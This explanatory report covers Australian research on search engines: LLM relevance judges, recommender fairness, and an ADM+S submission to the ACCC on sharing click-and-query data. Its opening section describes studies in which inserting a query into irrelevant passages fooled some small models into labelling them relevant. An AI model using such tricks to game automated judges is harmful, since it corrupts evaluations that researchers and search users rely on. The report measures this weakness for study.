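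Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the scale from 0 to 3, the models labelled 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human judges did, and 5% to 12% lower. Their confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right, so researchers can't find the bad labels by looking for low confidence. Adding the query to an irrelevant passage still led some models to label it relevant. Google's Gemma labelled most such passages as perfectly relevant, but Qwen and Mistral were fairly resistant.

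The same team also tried the opposite test, adding a sentence that answered the query without using any of its words to the top of irrelevant passages. For "do goldfish grow", the sentence was about orange cyprinids increasing in size. Most models gave these passages a 1 or a 2, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. That seems a little harsh, because such a passage fits the official description of a 2, an answer hidden among extraneous information.

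Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found that some models accepted too many irrelevant articles and others rejected too many relevant ones when judging whole Wikipedia articles. Meta's small Llama 3.1 identified at least 90% of the relevant articles but correctly rejected only about 30% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highest. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were too strict and missed between 28% and 43% of the relevant articles.

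Saha's team also found only a weak link between Llama's scores for irrelevant articles and how well those articles matched the query's words, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28. They present this as contradicting Alaofi's result, but it may not, because search systems had already ranked all these articles in the top 100, so most probably contained many of the query's words. Inserting a query into random text is a cleaner test of the words' effect alone.

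These three studies used small or older models, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. GPT-4o's good results in 2024 suggest that better models are harder to fool with repeated words. Testing whether they are also free of subtler preferences is harder, because researchers have to think of a bias before they can look for it.

### Unequal service in recommender systems

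Sanderson has also studied unequal service in recommender systems, which suggest films, products or places without a query. This work did have the centre's funding. In *More Is Less* (Xuan, Chan and colleagues, 2023), he and three RMIT colleagues asked whether these systems work better for people who use them a lot. They ran six recommendation algorithms on ten public datasets, including film ratings and Amazon purchases, and divided users into ten groups by how much data the system had on them.

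Whether heavy or light users were served better depended on the measure. Precision, the share of recommended items that a person likes, was higher for heavy users in every dataset. Recall, the share of all the items a person likes that the system recommends, was often higher for light users. Suppose a system recommends ten films each to a heavy user who likes 100 films in the test data and a light user who likes two. If the heavy user likes five of the recommended films and the light user likes one, precision is 0.5 for the heavy user and 0.1 for the light user, but recall is 0.05 for the heavy user and 0.5 for the light user.

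The paper concludes that recommendations may get worse, as measured by recall, as people use a system more. Much of this follows from how recall is calculated, since ten recommendations can cover at most a tenth of the heavy user's 100 films. The study also compared different people rather than following the same people over time. More usefully, the paper points out that a company could appear to have removed an inequality between users just by switching measures.

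The paper is part of CARES, a wider project with Sanderson as lead investigator. The project aims to develop a recommender that shares limited resources fairly, according to ADM+S's *Considerate and Accurate Multi-party Recommender Systems for Constrained Resources*. An ordinary recommender might send everyone to the same popular restaurant, which doesn't help once it is full. The project's publications include a method for recommending places that accounts for their capacity, and a study of whether shared e-scooters encroach on footpaths, where the people affected may not use the app.

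## Advice to Australia's competition regulator on search

Volunteers and simulated searchers can show researchers what Google returns, but only Google knows what everyone else types and clicks on. In April 2024, during the last year of the ACCC's five-year inquiry into digital platforms, Sanderson and four colleagues advised the regulator on how outsiders could study this kind of information.

### Why the regulator returned to search

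The Australian government ordered the inquiry on 10 February 2020. It covered search engines, social media, private messaging, online marketplaces and data brokers. The regulator reported every six months from September 2020, according to the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry 2020-25*. Its third report, in 2021, found that Google had 94% of the Australian search market, and that Google's deals with phone and browser makers to be the default search engine had probably helped to keep rivals out. Google paid US$26.3 billion for such deals worldwide in 2021, according to a US court judgment cited in the ninth report, the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry* (2024).

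By 2024 a new European Union law, the Digital Markets Act, restricted how Google ran its search engine, and chatbots had given people another way to look things up. The ACCC gave both as reasons to examine search again in *Digital Platform Services Inquiry*, an issues paper of 18 March 2024 that listed questions for the public to answer.

In *Submission to the Digital platform services inquiry* (2024), Sanderson, Daniel Angus, Aaron Snoswell, Dana McKay and Johanne Trippas answered six of the questions. They replied on 17 April, the deadline, and thanked Axel Bruns for his input. The centre's research council grant paid for part of the work.

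Sanderson and colleagues gave their longest answer to question 8, which asked how best to share click-and-query data while protecting people's privacy. Click-and-query data records what people type into a search engine and what they do with the results. The ACCC asked because access to this data affects competition. A search engine improves by learning from its users' clicks, so the engine with the most users tends to stay ahead. In 2022 the regulator had suggested that the largest platforms might have to share some of this data with their rivals. Sanderson and colleagues answered a slightly different question, about how researchers could use such data to hold platforms to account.

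### Why rankings are not enough

Suppose a study finds that two adverts for solar panels appear above the regulator's guide whenever someone searches for "why is my power bill so high". The researchers can't tell from the page whether most people skip the adverts or click on them, but only the second case is likely to cost many people money. Sanderson and colleagues therefore argue that outsiders need to know what people saw and clicked on as well as what the engine ranked. They call this observability, a term Rieder and Hofmann proposed in 2020 as a more practical way to think about holding platforms to account.

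Very little of this information is public. Although companies gave the ACCC confidential information, its published figures on where people click come from Backlinko, a search marketing website. They suggest that 27.6% of clicks on ordinary Google results go to the first one, and that only 0.63% of users click on anything on the second page.

The submission's main example was advertising. Google and Meta run online libraries where anyone can look up the adverts now running on their services. These contain a copy of each advert and some details of who placed it, but not who saw it or clicked on it. Political adverts come with a little more, such as an estimate of how many people saw them. In its own submission, Google (2024) mentions its library as a way to see who is advertising. That is useful, but researchers can't tell from a copy of a gambling advert whether it reaches young people. ADM+S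 had already run a study in which volunteers donated the adverts they encountered. Sanderson and colleagues thought that research like this could cover far more people if the platforms supplied the data.

### Borrowing a model from Facebook

They recommended copying Meta's URL Shares dataset, which covers links that people shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times. Researchers can see how many people viewed, clicked on, shared or reacted to each link, how often users flagged it as false news, and how often people shared it without clicking on it. Researchers apply through Social Science One, an initiative that gives academics access to Facebook data.

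Meta protects privacy partly by grouping people. A researcher can see how many times women aged 35 to 44 in Australia clicked on a link, but nothing about any one of them. Grouping isn't enough when a group is small. If the count for men over 65 in a tiny country goes from 0 to 1 on the day a man that age joins Facebook, anyone who knows he joined can work out that he clicked on the link.

Meta therefore adds random noise to the counts, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

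published count = true count + noise, where noise ~ N(0, σ²)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation (σ), or typical size, of 40. A true count of 1 might come out as 37 or −22, which reveals nothing about the grandfather. A true count of 50,000 might come out as 50,037, an error of less than 0.1%. Adding groups together also reduces the relative error. The noise in a total of 100 groups has a standard deviation of √100 × 40 = 400, which is ten times that of a single group, but the total has about a hundred times as many clicks.

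This is a form of differential privacy. The usual definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A method M of publishing results is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. In other words, anything a researcher might see is almost as likely with the grandfather's data as without it.

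Researchers must submit a research plan, including an ethics plan that their institution has approved, for Social Science One to review. They then work in a secure online "cleanroom", which Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* describes as a server where they write database queries and analyse the output. They can export their results but not the raw data.

Sanderson and colleagues admitted that this might frustrate some research, but considered it a fair compromise while researchers tested the model. That judgement seems a little generous, since Facebook still hadn't released the full dataset more than a year and a half after the project began. Social Science One complained in a statement on the Social Science Research Council's website that academics had nothing close to adequate access.

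Checking other researchers' work is also awkward. Under Meta's *Policy guide*, researchers can't share the raw data or research outputs with anyone who hasn't signed Meta's agreement. After a review, they can publish the ID numbers of the links they studied, but anyone who wants to repeat the analysis must apply for access. Social Science One's *Request for Proposals* states that Facebook has no right to review academic results before publication, so the review of ID numbers is presumably only a privacy check.

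The rule that a link needs 100 public shares to enter the dataset causes a subtler problem. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* reports that the monthly numbers of links, shares and comments followed nearly the same path in 46 very different countries between 2017 and 2021. The paper attributes this to Facebook's changes to its news feed, which affected how many links reached the threshold. A researcher could easily mistake such a change for a shift in public interest.

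The dataset is also getting old. It ends on 31 October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT and nearly 18 months before Sanderson and colleagues recommended the model. Meta's undated *Other research tools and data catalogue* still lists it.

### Google's objection

In its submission of 3 May 2024, Google opposes compulsory data sharing. It points out that people's searches contain passwords, tax file numbers and extracts from medical reports, and argues that no filter can reliably find them all. It thinks the best protection is to release a query only if people have entered it often enough. Google already does this in Europe, where the Digital Markets Act obliges it to offer rival search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. This removes rare queries, which makes the data less useful. Google would rather let users transfer their own data to other companies.

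Google has an obvious interest in not helping its competitors, but the point about passwords is good, and Sanderson and colleagues don't address it. Unlike a link that a hundred people have shared publicly, a search query may well be secret, and adding noise to the number of people who typed it doesn't hide the words.

Losing the rare queries would especially harm research on who gets poor results. "Power bill" would pass any threshold, but a roundabout question like the one written for Noah, the child, might not. A secure environment could help if it let vetted researchers study rare queries and take out only totals. That wouldn't satisfy rival search engines, which want data they can feed into their own ranking software. A single arrangement is therefore unlikely to suit both the competition the ACCC had in mind and the scrutiny Sanderson and colleagues wanted.

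Google's alternative has the same weakness as a browser plugin, because the data would come only from people who chose to hand it over.

### Predictions about AI

Sanderson and colleagues also answered questions about generative AI, and some of these answers have lasted better than others.

They thought the most striking change, which searchers couldn't see, was the use of language models to produce the relevance labels that train search engines. In a talk at RMIT in May 2023, Microsoft revealed that GPT-4 was producing most of these labels for Bing, work that a large team of crowdworkers had done before. Other search companies wanted to do the same, and Australian ones had told the group privately that they were exploring it. The submission describes the labels as very cheap and of relatively high quality. It doesn't mention that Sanderson's own experiments that year found some models were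 easily fooled.

They tentatively concluded that chatbots compete with search engines, citing an RMIT study of prompts that crowdworkers had given to Google's chatbot. Nearly half the prompts had no follow-up, and 36% of users wrote prompts that averaged 15 words or fewer, much like web searches. The evidence was thin, since a short prompt may just as well be a request for a poem, but the conclusion looks right. Three months later, OpenAI launched a prototype search engine and planned to build parts of it into ChatGPT. Google's overhaul in May 2026 brought search and chatbots closer still.

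Google still had 94% of the Australian search engine market in August 2024. That figure compares search engines only with each other, so it does not show whether Google had lost users to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

They also warned that adverts inside a chatbot's answer could be harder to tell apart from the rest of the answer. Bing's chatbot already had such adverts, and in May 2024 Google announced a test of adverts within AI Overviews in the United States, in a section labelled "sponsored". The ACCC found that search companies that depend on advertising appear to have made their adverts more prominent and harder to distinguish over the years.

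Their judgement on speed has aged worst. They wrote that Google and Bing aim to answer within a quarter of a second, because people search less when results are slow, and that it was exceptionally hard to make a system with generative AI that fast. This was true at the time. The ACCC cites tests from 2023 in which Google's experimental AI search took 4 seconds, Perplexity took 6.5 and Bing's chatbot took 13. But search engines adopted AI despite the delay, as Weinbrand's audit of AI Overviews showed a year later. A search engine can show its links at once and add the summary a moment later, and people may not mind waiting for an answer that saves them from opening several pages. The research on impatience that the submission cites dates from 2013, when people were mostly waiting for a list of links.

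### The case for varied results

When the ACCC asked how people judge a search engine, Sanderson and colleagues replied that users mainly want to find what they need quickly. People also often, but not always, prefer results that match their beliefs. The group argued that variety also matters and that the industry underrates it. Varied results let people learn things they weren't looking for, have new ideas and change their minds. Searchers in the studies the group cites found this useful or even delightful. An engine designed only for speed and convenience would leave some needs unmet. The group adds that such an engine would probably also affect creativity, productivity and polarisation, but cites no direct evidence for this.

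The ACCC partly agreed. Many searches have a single right answer, and variety may only add irrelevant pages. Variety is more useful when someone wants to compare products or points of view, or when the query is ambiguous, such as "Jaguar", which may mean the animal or the car. The regulator was also concerned that AI summaries might rest on one source or very few. Many people never reach a second source. The ACCC calculated that 43% of searches for Australia's 1,000 most popular queries ended without a click on any result.

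### What the regulator used

The ACCC released its ninth report on 4 December 2024. The ACCC made no new recommendations and repeated its earlier call for regulatory reform.

The next day ADM+S (2024) announced that its submission had contributed significant insights to the report, particularly through the Australian Search Experience. However, the submission doesn't describe that project. The ACCC did use the project's finding that personalisation was minimal and its plan to study how people word their queries, but the footnotes cite the project's web page rather than the submission. The credit for the finding therefore belongs to Bruns and the first phase.

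The ACCC's footnotes cite the submission at least four times, twice for the point that people want fast results, once for the value of variety, and once for adverts in chatbot answers. The regulator also cites a 2022 paper led by Alaofi on query wording.

Sanderson and colleagues gave the most space to their argument about observability, but none of these citations concerns it, and it seems to have had little effect. When the ACCC discusses data sharing under the European law, it cites Google and Ecosia, a small search engine company that thinks the law doesn't go far enough, and treats data sharing as a matter between competitors.

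### Since the inquiry

The ACCC still wanted the binding codes for the largest platforms that it had proposed in 2022. A code for search could oblige Google to share click-and-query data with rivals, though the regulator had said this should wait until after any reform of privacy law. The government had agreed to the codes in principle.

The inquiry's final report came out on 23 June 2025 and, according to the ACCC's *March 2025 final report* (2025), dealt mostly with other subjects, including app stores, cloud computing and online games. In its *Digital platform services inquiry final report* (2025), the ACCC welcomed the government's commitment to a new digital competition regime and urged it to pass the necessary law promptly. After five years of inquiry, the government had promised legislation, but Google was not yet required to share search data in Australia.

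ADM+S is also trying to improve outside scrutiny without waiting for such a law. The Australian Internet Observatory is a four-year project to give researchers shared tools for studying search engines, social media, video services and chatbots. RMIT leads it with five other universities, and the Australian Research Data Commons supports it through a government infrastructure program, according to the launch announcement in India Education Diary, *RMIT Announces Research Facility Focused on Internet Algorithms and AI Effects*. Julian Thomas, who leads both the observatory and the centre, said the idea came from the centre's own projects, where researchers had found few reliable tools for collecting this kind of data.

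With shared tools, researchers should not have to build a new plugin for each study, and they can use the tools without an invitation from Google or Meta. If the tools rely on volunteers, as the centre's earlier studies of search and advertising did, they will still miss what most people see and click on.
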